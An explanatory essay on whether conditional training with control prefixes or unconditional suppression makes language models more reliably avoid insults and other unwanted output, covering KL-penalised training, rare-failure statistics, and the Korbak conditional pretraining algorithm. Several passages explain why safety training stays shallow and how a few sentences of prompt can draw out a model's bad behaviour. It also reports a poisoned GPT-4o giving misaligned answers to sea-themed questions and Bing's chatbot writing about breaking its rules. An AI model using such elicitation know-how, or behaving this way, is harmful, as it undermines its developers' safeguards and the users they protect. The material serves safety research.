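# Conditional training and unconditional suppression in language models: which is easier to make reliable?

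## What is being compared, and what would count as reliable?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they also pick up things their developers don't want them to repeat, such as abuse, falsehoods and people's private addresses.

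A developer has two ways to deal with such a behaviour. Unconditional suppression is any training meant to make the behaviour rare in every context. Conditional training leaves the behaviour in the model but ties it to a control prefix, a token or short text before the model's output that marks which kind of output should follow. The developer labels the training text with these prefixes, and the model learns a separate distribution of outputs for each. The developer then runs the model without the prefix for unwanted output, or with the opposite prefix. Since 2023, several research groups have run experiments that bear on which method is more reliable. To interpret them, we need some idea of what a language model computes, and we need to decide what "reliable" means.

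### From probabilities to text

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define a language model as a function that maps a context (the text so far) to a probability for every possible next token. Generating an answer is then a loop. The program computes the probabilities, draws one token at random in accordance with them, appends it to the context and starts again, until it draws an end marker or hits a length limit. This random draw is called sampling, and because of it the same question can get different answers. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

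$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell} p(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell})$$

The network itself produces a score $s_i$ for each token $i$, and a formula known as the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the usual form:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets when running the model. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The exponential of any number is positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. In an example from Keskar and colleagues, a well-trained model asked for the capital of Australia puts most of its probability on Canberra but leaves a little for Melbourne, Sydney and Perth. An operator can exclude the unlikely tokens by sampling only from the highest-scoring ones. This removes only tokens that rank low in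 the current context, and an insult may not rank low when the user has just been insulting.

Temperature strongly affects how often rare outputs appear. Suppose that at some point in an answer an insulting word scores five points below a polite one. The polite word is then about 148 times as likely as the insulting one at a temperature of 1.0, and about 1,265 times as likely at 0.7. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to a single prompt at both settings and got no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A failure rate therefore describes a model at particular sampling settings, and a rate measured at a low temperature may understate how often the model fails at higher ones.

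### What training changes

In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to each token that actually came next. The resulting model imitates the text, including any insults in it. Fine-tuning usually continues the same kind of adjustment on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a few thousand courteous replies to customers.

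Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. In the version that uses human feedback, as described in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the model generates two answers to a prompt and a person marks the better one. Training then raises a reward that reflects such preferences, minus a KL penalty that grows as the model moves away from the pretrained distribution. The penalty keeps the model's language coherent and discourages it from exploiting flaws in the reward, but it also pulls the model back towards the distribution that contained the insults.

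Developers run these stages in sequence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) first describes fine-tuning on instructions, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it accounts for a growing part of the improvement in AI systems. Either method of dealing with insults can be used at more than one stage. To suppress them, a developer can filter rude documents out of the pretraining data, fine-tune on polite answers, or penalise rude answers in reinforcement learning. For conditional training, a developer can add control prefixes to pretraining text or to fine-tuning text. In each case, the effect has to survive any later stages of training.

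### Never, or only after the prefix

A company that runs a model as a customer-support assistant may not want it to insult people. Unconditional suppression aims to make the model never insult anyone. In conditional training, the developer puts a "rude" prefix before rude sentences in the training text and a "polite" prefix before the others, aiming for a model that insults people only after the rude prefix. The company then runs the assistant with no prefix, or with the polite prefix before every reply.

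The technique began as a way to steer style. Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They placed control codes in front of the training text, mostly to indicate where it came from. There were around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Given the opening words "A knife", the model produced a horror story under the code for horror and a satisfied customer's comment under the code for product reviews. A further code for the star rating switched reviews between praise and complaint, and the developers were not trying to eliminate the complaints.

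In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled text by quality instead of origin, using one control token for acceptable text and another for the rest, and compared this method with several others. Anil and colleagues followed up that year by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data, and got good results on toxic language, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). In a 2023 essay, Roger Dearnaley extended the Korbak study into a general claim about control that covered offensive language, deceit and power-seeking.

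That claim is puzzling because the conditional aim doesn't look easier than suppression. Let $I(x)$ be the probability that the model insults someone in context $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest rate the company will accept. Suppression requires $I(x) \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$. The conditional aim requires the same in every context without the rude prefix. The company never means to use the prefix, so the two requirements are identical for its customers. A model that never insults anybody trivially satisfies "only after the prefix", but if the developer also wants the prefix to work, the conditional aim becomes harder, since the model has to stay able to insult while doing so only after the prefix.

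One possible answer is that the operator controls the prefix. If the operator puts the polite prefix before every reply, the model has to behave well only in contexts that carry this constant, familiar signal, rather than in all contexts. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink or vanish when the prefix is missing or when users can write it themselves.

The contrast hypothesis is that a model learns to distinguish rude text from polite text better when it trains on labelled examples of both than when it trains on polite text alone. A model trained only on polite text has seen few examples of what it should avoid. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained with the rude text labelled should produce fewer insults under the polite prefix than one trained with the rude text deleted, even when a user tries to provoke them.

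A third answer is that conditional training can use the pretraining objective instead of working against it. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model to predict the rude text in its data, and a developer who suppresses insults afterwards has to lower those probabilities again. If each text is labelled with a polite or rude prefix, the rude text can stay in the data, because the model learns to associate it with the rude prefix. The same objective teaches the model to be polite after the polite prefix. If this is right, conditional training should reduce general ability only slightly, and its results should keep improving with more training.

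The three can diverge. Suppose conditional training performs better than unconditional suppression when the polite prefix is present, but worse when it is absent. That would favour the operator hypothesis over the idea that the model has learned a clean boundary, and a developer who cannot guarantee the prefix would have little reason to prefer conditional training.

### What to measure

The hit rate is how often the behaviour appears when its prefix is present. The leak rate is how often it appears when the prefix is absent or the opposite prefix is present. Customers care only about leaks, but the hit rate also matters to researchers. A model that rarely produces insults even after the rude prefix has not learned to condition on it, so its low leak rate is no evidence for conditional training.

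*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports such a test for inoculation prompting, in which the developer fine-tunes a model on data containing a bad behaviour, under a prompt that asks for that behaviour, and then uses the model without the prompt. The experimenters evaluated each model both with no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and with the training prompt restored.

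"Absent" needs a careful definition, because a prompt can omit the prefix and still resemble the training prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the bad behaviour was supposed to appear only with a newly invented token. The researchers tested prompts that left out the token but included cues resembling the training prompt, such as a sentence telling the assistant that it was in quarantine mode. Every cue they tried raised the rate of misaligned answers. A leak rate measured only on prompts with no trace of the prefix would have missed this increase.

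This is one example of how the average and the worst case can differ. If $q(x)$ is how often each context turns up in use, the average leak rate is $\sum_x q(x)\,I(x)$ and the worst case is the largest $I(x)$ among contexts without the rude prefix. If one phrasing always draws an insult but only one customer in 10,000 uses it, it adds 0.01 percentage points to the average. The company may accept that until somebody posts the phrasing online. Korbak and colleagues measured both average and worst-case behavior. They averaged a toxicity score over 4,096 samples that the model wrote without a prompt, examined the worst-scoring tail separately, and ran an automated search for prompts that would provoke toxic text. They scored the text with a classifier that estimates how likely it is to be toxic, which included insults, profanity and threats. A different classifier would give different rates for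 the same model.

A fair comparison also needs to measure persistence and capability loss. Persistence is whether the hit and leak rates hold after further training, including training unrelated to insults. Capability loss is how much less useful the model becomes. A support assistant that always returns a blank page has a leak rate of zero but is useless, and heavy filtering could cause a milder version of the same problem. To check for this, Korbak and colleagues measured how far each model's output distribution was from that of GPT-3, a much larger model, and how well each model did on standard language and programming tasks.

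### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester collects 800 answers without the rude prefix and finds no insult in any of them. If the true leak rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{800}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%. For $n$ answers:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

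The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 800 clean answers, the bound is just under 0.4%, or about one insult in 270 replies. An assistant that writes 100,000 replies a day could send more than 300 insults daily and still be consistent with the test result.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that an effect nobody observed may still exist. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. Zero failures on 520 prompts give an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, and zero on 2,100 give 0.14%. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a tester needs roughly 30,000 answers without a failure.

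Small tests are a particular problem when comparing two methods. Suppose one method leaves a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 10,000. On 800 answers each, the worse model shows no leaks about 45% of the time and the better one about 92% of the time, so both score zero in roughly two comparisons out of five, hiding a tenfold difference. Larger samples would help, as would a more directed search. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible continuations of a prompt for harmful ones and add up their probabilities, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true rate. This can refute the claim that a model never produces harmful output for a given prompt, even when ordinary sampling has found none.

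The arithmetic also assumes that answers are independent, which they seldom are in test sets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups, because related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. If the 800 answers are 100 answers to each of eight questions and $\rho$ is only 0.1, they are equivalent to about 73 independent answers, and the bound rises from 0.4% to around 4%. Kaur treats the adjusted bound as a rough guide. It is rougher still when a test has no failures, because $\rho$ cannot then be estimated from the results.

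Even a very large sample is evidence only about the kind of prompt it contains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a real case with exactly the numbers above. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, then asked it eight everyday questions, sampling 100 answers to each at temperature 1. None of the answers was misaligned. They also asked versions of the same questions that alluded to the sea. The model had given only harmless replies to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, which is more than twenty times the bound that 800 clean answers would seem to guarantee.

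## Why is it hard to make a pretrained model never do something?

A model that samples from a softmax cannot be trained to never produce a given text, because the softmax gives every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, a probability above zero. This includes every insult. Unlikelihood training lowers the scores of the tokens in unwanted text, and filtering the training data removes examples that would have raised them, but neither can bring a probability to zero. An operator can force some probabilities to zero after training by excluding low-ranked tokens, or by checking each answer and resampling if it fails. These methods only prevent unwanted text that the cut-off excludes or the checker detects.

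A behavior can have a probability above zero and still be too rare to matter in practice. If the probability is $10^{-40}$ per answer, no company will ever see it happen. The practical difficulty depends on how small the probability gets, how many answers the model writes, and whether the probability stays small in every context.

### Small rates and many answers

Suppose a model insults the customer with probability $p$ in each answer, independently. The chance of at least one insult in $n$ answers is

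$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model insults users in 1 of every 100,000 answers, the chance of at least one insult is about 10% after 10,000 answers and 63% after 100,000. A million answers would contain about ten insults on average, and the chance of getting none is around 0.005%. A test of 800 answers would miss the problem more than 99% of the time. This failure rate may be tolerable for insults, but it probably isn't for working instructions for making a poison gas.

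Real prompts differ in how likely they are to draw out a behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the behaviour in one sampled answer. If prompt $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. The same ten insults per million could come from ten prompts that always draw an insult, which gives the developer ten prompts to fix. They could also come from a million prompts with a 1 in 100,000 chance each, which leaves no particular prompt to fix. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous.

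"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" presents a method for using a small test to predict how likely the worst prompts in a large deployment are to elicit a behavior. The test has to record each prompt's elicitation probability, because a pass or fail result doesn't show how close the prompt came to failing. The paper reports that as the number of prompts $n$ grows, the negative logarithm of the largest elicitation probability shrinks roughly as a power of $n$. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the negative logarithm (base 10) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

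Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, mostly with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of several thousand. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% of the time for a simpler statistical model, but a developer who relied on a single forecast could still be badly wrong.

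The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and their largest deployments were only a thousand times the size of the test. This kind of extrapolation would fail for the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on poisonous fish recipes, because its failures came on questions that alluded to the sea.

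*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses importance sampling to estimate the rate on one prompt with fewer samples. The experimenters alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. A harmful answer that the unsafe version writes 1,000 times as often as the original counts for one-thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to find a single case that rare. The method still requires someone to choose which prompts to test.

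### Why the likeliest behaviour is the hardest to remove

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows where suppression is weakest, because its ideal result has an exact formula. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the pretrained model gives answer $x$ in some context, $\pi(x)$ the probability after training, and $r(x)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

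The second sum is the KL divergence, written $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. The developer chooses $\beta$, the price of moving away. To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting that into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

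$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi=\pi^*$ is optimal. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof and notes that the result was already known from work that treats control as inference.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The pretrained model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. On this view, training updates the pretrained model's probabilities instead of replacing them, and a strong prior can persist despite a lot of evidence against it.

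To see how much survives, suppose that all polite answers in a context get the same reward and all insulting ones get a reward lower by $\Delta$. The formula then reduces to a rule about odds:

$$\text{new odds of an insult}=\text{prior odds}\times e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

With $\Delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. It is the same in every context, but the results are very different:

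| Chance of an insult before training | Chance after training | Roughly one insult in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00005% | 2.2 million answers |
| 50% | 0.0045% | 22,000 answers |
| 99% | 0.45% | 220 answers |
| 99.99% | 31% | 3 answers |

A polite question about a refund might belong in the first row. A long transcript in which both speakers have been trading abuse might belong in the last two rows, because a pretrained model imitates text and such transcripts usually continue with more abuse. A developer who tested only refund questions would find nothing wrong.

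To reduce the chance of an insult to a given target, the reward gap must be at least $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of prior odds to target odds. For a target of one in a million with $\beta=0.1$, a context where the prior chance of an insult is 1% needs a gap of about 0.92, and one where it is 99% needs about 1.84. No gap is large enough for every context unless the prior odds have an upper limit.

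The best distribution still contains a small share of insults, even though removing them completely would carry only a finite penalty. If insults had a 99% chance, removing them and keeping the polite answers in their old proportions would give a KL divergence of about 4.6, which is a penalty of 0.46 when $\beta=0.1$. That is well below the 0.99 in reward that the model gains on average by avoiding insults. But as the probability of an insult approaches zero, the penalty rises more and more steeply, without limit, while the gain from each further reduction stays the same. Past some point, reducing the probability further adds more penalty than reward.

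A developer could lower $\beta$. Halving it squares the multiplier, which cuts the probability in the 99% context from 0.45% to about 0.00002%. However, as $\beta$ goes to zero, the model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and cite cases in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks, where the text became less fluent and more repetitive. A better algorithm can't entirely avoid the tradeoff between reward and KL distance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the highest reward that any method can reach at a given KL distance, and finds that sampling several answers and keeping the best, an existing method, comes close to it.

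For a system that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues suggest defining a target distribution by multiplying the pretrained model's probability for each text, $\pi_0(x)$, by zero if the text contains a curse word and by one otherwise, then rescaling. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, so the distribution doesn't collapse. But the developer still has to train a network to match this target, and a network with a softmax can only bring a probability close to zero. Discarding and redrawing any answer that contains a curse word matches the target exactly, at least for words that a program can recognise.

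The formula describes an ideal that real training may not reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Even so, reinforcement learning does seem to favour staying close to the pretrained distribution. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to find the solution closest to the original model among those that solve the new task, whereas fine-tuning on supplied examples can move it arbitrarily far. They count this as an advantage because the model forgets less of what it knew, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants the model to forget how to insult people.

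Rare behaviours are also hard to remove with reinforcement learning, because the trainer can penalise only the answers that the model writes during training. Once insults are down to one in two million answers in some context, a run that samples a few hundred thousand will probably never see one. Insults may still be likely in other contexts, such as after a long abusive transcript, but if the training prompts don't include such a transcript, the reward never applies there directly.

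A control prefix might help. If a polite prefix cuts the chance of an insult from 99% to 50% before reward training, then by the odds rule the same training leaves about a hundredth as many insults as it would without the prefix. Whether it can do this depends on how well the model has learned the prefix.

### A theorem about prompts

So far we have held the context fixed, but users choose what they type, and a prompt can move the model from the top row of the table to the bottom. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, such a prompt always exists.

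They start by writing the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P_-$ is a badly behaved component and $P_+$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. One can think of two authors, one rude and one polite, and a lottery at the start that decides which of them writes the whole text. A reader who sees only the text so far can work out the odds that the rude author is writing. After a prompt $s$, these odds are

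$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Each sentence that the rude author would be more likely to write raises the odds of that author. Suppose each sentence written by the rude author adds at least $d$, on average, to the log odds. Then about $\frac{1}{d}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ such sentences are enough to offset the small starting weight $\alpha$, after which the model writes mostly as the rude author would.

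For the full theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the two components stay distinguishable by at least $d$ per sentence however long the text gets. They also assume that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt at all. Then for any margin $\delta$, there is a prompt of

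$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model scores below $\gamma+\delta$ on average.

Because the prompt length needed to bring out a bad component depends on the logarithm of $\frac{1}{\alpha}$, making the component much rarer adds little to that length. Ignoring the terms that don't involve $\alpha$, a component with a weight of one in a million and $d=5$ takes about three sentences to bring out, and making it a thousand times rarer adds only about a sentence and a half. Wolf and colleagues estimated both quantities for models in the Llama family. They got values of 18 to 30 for $\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ and 5 to 20 for $d$, which gives between one and six sentences. In one experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, the estimate was three sentences, and the model's behaviour did change at around that length. But they couldn't extract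 the true components from a model, so they used a version fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute for $P_-$.

They also considered a fixed instruction to behave well, which the operator puts before the user's text. It helps, but the length of the prompt needed to overcome it grows only in proportion to the instruction's length, and in their experiment the standard instruction delayed the bad behavior by about one sentence. A polite prefix in conditional training sits in the same position. But a rude author might also have been given an ordinary instruction to be polite, while a control token that only ever preceded polite text in training could count as much stronger evidence for the polite author. One token might then have the effect of many sentences of instruction. The theorem would still apply if a bad component remained, but the prompt might have to be long.

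How much this matters for real models depends mainly on whether the bad component exists in the required form. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but it is a strong assumption that the worse part stays bad after every prompt. If the training data contains many texts that begin with abuse and end with an apology, the model may treat an apology as a likely continuation of abuse, and then no component will stay bad after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic assumptions might give different results. Their guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence, and they note that limiting prompt length could be a safeguard.

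A second objection, that the remaining rate may be too small to matter, is convincing for ordinary customers. A company whose users ask about refunds has little to fear from a component with a weight of $e^{-18}$, or about one in 66 million, if their questions give no evidence in its favour. The objection is much less convincing if some users are trying to get a bad answer, since they can supply the evidence themselves, and the amount they need grows only logarithmically as the weight shrinks. Users may also supply it by accident, for example by writing angrily. The rate that a developer measures on ordinary questions is therefore a good guide only to ordinary use.

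### The Waluigi effect

Training might make a bad component easier to reach, not just leave it in place. Cleo Nardo proposed this on the forum LessWrong in 2023 and named it the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. The essay *thoughts on the waluigi effect* states the hypothesis that after you train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The idea is that a model that has learned to play a polite assistant has also learned most of what it needs to play that assistant's opposite. Fiction provides many patterns for the switch, such as the friendly character who turns out to have been wicked all along.

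The evidence that training a model to behave well makes the opposite behaviour easier to elicit is mostly anecdotal. The LessWrong wiki entry *waluigi effect* counts most successful attempts to make chatbots break their rules as examples. It also mentions purported screenshots from February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, asked for a story about itself, wrote about a chatbot that wanted to be free of its rules and broke them. Such cases show that a well-behaved model can still produce the opposite behaviour, but this would also be true if training had left some of the original behaviour in place. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to show that the behaviour was harder to elicit before the training.

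Wolf and colleagues came closest to a test when they repeated their measurements on a pretrained model without reinforcement learning and found that $d$ was about five times smaller for both behaviours they tried. They conjecture that reinforcement learning may make the bad component rarer but also more distinct, so that each sentence of evidence counts for more. If $d$ rises fivefold, $\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ must also rise fivefold just to keep the required prompt the same length. A component that began with a weight of 1% would need to drop to one in ten billion. They also observe that pretrained models are easy to provoke even without this training, which does not fit well with the claim that training makes the opposite behaviour easier to elicit.

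The odds rule is another reason to doubt the Waluigi effect. In the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, the odds of an insult fall by the same factor in every context where the reward applies, so insults can't become more likely in any of those contexts. If the Waluigi effect happens, it has to come from differences between real training and this ideal, such as contexts that the reward never covered. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* argues more narrowly that training for a desirable property shouldn't make its opposite easier to elicit when the property is simple and both are already common in the training data, as seems true of politeness.

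### What changes inside the model

The odds rule and the theorem would matter little if suppression removed the machinery that produces insults. To see whether it does, Lee, Bai and colleagues looked inside GPT-2 medium, a small and by then old model, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). DPO trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. Measuring against this copy restrains the model in much the same way as a KL penalty.

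Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's running representation of the text, scaled by how active the neuron is. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors make toxic words more likely. They then trained the model on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic continuations, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Small adjustments across the earlier layers had shifted the representation so that it activated the toxic neurons less strongly, but the neurons' vectors had hardly changed. The researchers could bring toxicity back to its original level without retraining.

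Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which examined four models of up to eight billion parameters. In each pretrained model, they set only the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their activity after DPO. This reproduced just 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type, with slightly over half moving away from toxicity and the others towards it. Both studies found that the weights barely change, so the capability probably remains. But the suppression is the small net effect of shifts in a very large number of neurons, so a developer can't complete it by deleting a few of them.

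DPO lowered the average toxicity score in all four models from about 0.5 to between 0.19 and 0.25. This is a large improvement, but the scores are still far from zero. The prompts had been selected for provoking toxic text. The odds rule predicts that the most toxicity will remain on such prompts, but nobody has checked whether the measured scores match its predictions.

Suppression can also be uneven within a single answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the pretrained models they came from. Using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, they measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of the answer. The predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens, and after that the chat models predicted almost the same continuation as the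 pretrained ones.

A few opening tokens can be enough to make a pretrained model refuse, because it already tends to continue a refusal once one has begun. Qi and colleagues gave harmful requests to the pretrained Llama model, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by teaching the model only to begin with a refusal.

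In effect, the model writes its own control prefix in the opening words of its answer. The developer tried to suppress the behaviour unconditionally, but got a model whose good behaviour depends largely on how the answer begins. This weakens the contrast between unconditional suppression and conditional training. The suppression also fails when the opening goes wrong, which can happen by chance at a high sampling temperature. Qi and colleagues connect this weakness with several known ways of getting around safety training.

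Ordinary training produces this pattern. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through, so fine-tuning never shows the model how to recover from a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so there is little to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so the later tokens contribute little to the training update. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to training signals that are strong at the start of an answer and weaken later.

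These results are for common training methods, and other methods do better. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the models differ from the pretrained model further into the answer. Such training also undermines the assumption that a bad component stays bad after every prompt. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, in all three models tested, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

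In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described shallow safety training as normal in current models. Its method trains the model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before replying. This extends the effect of training over the whole assessment, but the reply still depends heavily on the decision. When the experimenters reversed the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly.

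When suppression is shallow, a model can keep writing harmful text even while its internal state contains clear information that the text is harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then read the model's internal state at that point. A simple classifier could use that state to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more easily the further the answer had gone. The same signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

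## How does training on a control prefix work, and what limits it?

A model with ordinary safety training can have a clear internal signal that its text is harmful and still keep writing it. Conditional training makes distinguishing harmful text from other text part of the task. Each piece of training text follows a label, so the model has to learn what the labels mean in order to predict the text well. Korbak and colleagues did this in pretraining with two labels and the usual training objective.

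### The algorithm

The developer first needs a program that scores text. Korbak and colleagues scored text for toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. For toxic language, a classifier estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. For personal information, they counted details such as names, addresses and phone numbers in each sentence, relative to its length. For code, they counted violations of a style guide in each line.

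A threshold then turns each score into a label, "good" or "bad". In the toxicity experiments, a sentence counted as good only if the classifier gave it a 0.00056 or lower probability of being toxic. For the other two tasks the threshold was zero, so a single phone number or style violation made the whole segment bad. The developer puts the matching control token in front of each sentence or line. Keskar and colleagues had labelled text more coarsely in CTRL, and Korbak and colleagues found finer labels worked substantially better.

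About 1% of sentences, chosen at random, get no control token. Ordinary text has no such tokens, so it differs from what a model trained only on labelled text has seen, and Korbak and colleagues suspected that this made their models look less capable. Leaving these sentences unlabelled brought the model's output distribution slightly closer to GPT-3's and barely changed how much unwanted text it produced.

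Training is then ordinary next-token prediction on the labelled text. For a document with segments $x^1, x^2, \ldots$ and labels $c^1, c^2, \ldots$, it raises

$$\log \pi(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots)$$

Because the labels are part of the sequence, the model learns both what kind of sentence follows a "good" token and how likely a "good" or "bad" token is, given the text so far.

To use the model, the operator starts the output with a "good" token and sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero at every step. If the "bad" token weren't blocked, the model could write one after its first polite sentence, as happens in many training documents, and then continue with an insult.

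In the experiments on toxicity and personal information, Korbak and colleagues also blocked the "good" token once the output had begun. The second sentence of an answer therefore starts without a label, which was true of only about one sentence in 100 during training. Those unlabelled sentences were a random sample of all the text, so for a model that had learned them perfectly, a missing label would carry no information. The first "good" token would then protect later sentences mainly by making the text before them polite. For code, the researchers let the model generate a new "good" token before each line and deleted the tokens afterwards, which is closer to the training format.

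The same procedure works in fine-tuning, but the developer has to add the two tokens to the model's vocabulary first. Korbak and colleagues set each new token's vector to the average of the existing tokens' vectors plus a little noise. Even so, the models became noticeably less capable and wrote noticeably more unwanted text during the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning.

### What the "good" token asks for

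With unlimited data and perfect learning, Bayes' rule gives the distribution that the model learns. If $x$ is the context and $y$ a possible continuation,

$$P(y \mid \text{good}, x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is the distribution an ordinary pretrained model would learn. $P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ is how often the labeller marks the continuation $y$ as good. The denominator is the same for every continuation in a given context, so it only rescales the result.

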